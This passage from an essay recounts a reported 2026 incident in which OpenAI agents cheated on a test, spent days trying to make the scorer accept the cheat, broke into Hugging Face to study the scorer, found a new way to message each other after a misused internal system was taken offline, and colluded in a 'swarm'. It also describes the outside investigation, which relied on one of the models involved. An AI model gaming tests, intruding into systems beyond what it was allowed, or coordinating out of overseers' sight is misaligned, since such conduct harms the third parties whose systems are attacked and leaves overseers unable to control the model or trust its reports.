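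OpenAI invited three outsiders to look into what the agents had been thinking. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They published their findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) explained that the agents had found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the automatic scorer accept it.

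Many of the agents believed the problems were impossible, and according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), some of the problems were. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the research into the scorer. An earlier report, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, said that the agents broke in to steal the solutions. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators later concluded that the agents wanted to understand how the scorer worked.

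The attack on Hugging Face was closer to Palisade's explanation than to Anthropic's, with a scoring program as the obstacle. It was neither retaliation nor self-defence, because Hugging Face hadn't attacked the agents or threatened to switch them off. Parts of it still resemble the films. Before the attack, OpenAI found agents misusing one of its internal systems, took the system offline and rebuilt it. The agents soon found another way to leave each other messages, much as Colossus looked for a new route to Guardian when the governments cut the line. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, wrote that readers would have dismissed the whole affair as "too on the nose" if someone had posted it as a story.

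The lack of a survival motive does not seem to have reassured the investigators. Cotra wrote that this incident felt more than halfway from those of six months earlier to a full AI takeover.

According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only what happened from 7 to 13 July. They had six days at the company and far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking. They didn't catch it lying about what it found, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had. METR wants outside investigators of such incidents to be able to run the models involved and study their training data. That access would also be the way to find out whether stories had anything to do with the hacking.

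The published accounts suggest the opposite of a drive to survive. Mother Jones describes agents "sacrificing" themselves for the good of the "swarm". One agent wrote, "We should obey collective", then stalled before the others apparently persuaded it to try an experiment that would make it fail its own task. If it was trying to help the group beat the scorer, this made sense, since losing one of 1,200 agents made little difference to the group. It may also have just picked up the way the other agents on the board were talking. M3GAN sacrificed herself to stop a killer, and the Machine in *Person of Interest* did so to stop a rival that was hunting its friends, whereas this agent accepted failure to learn more about how a test was scored.
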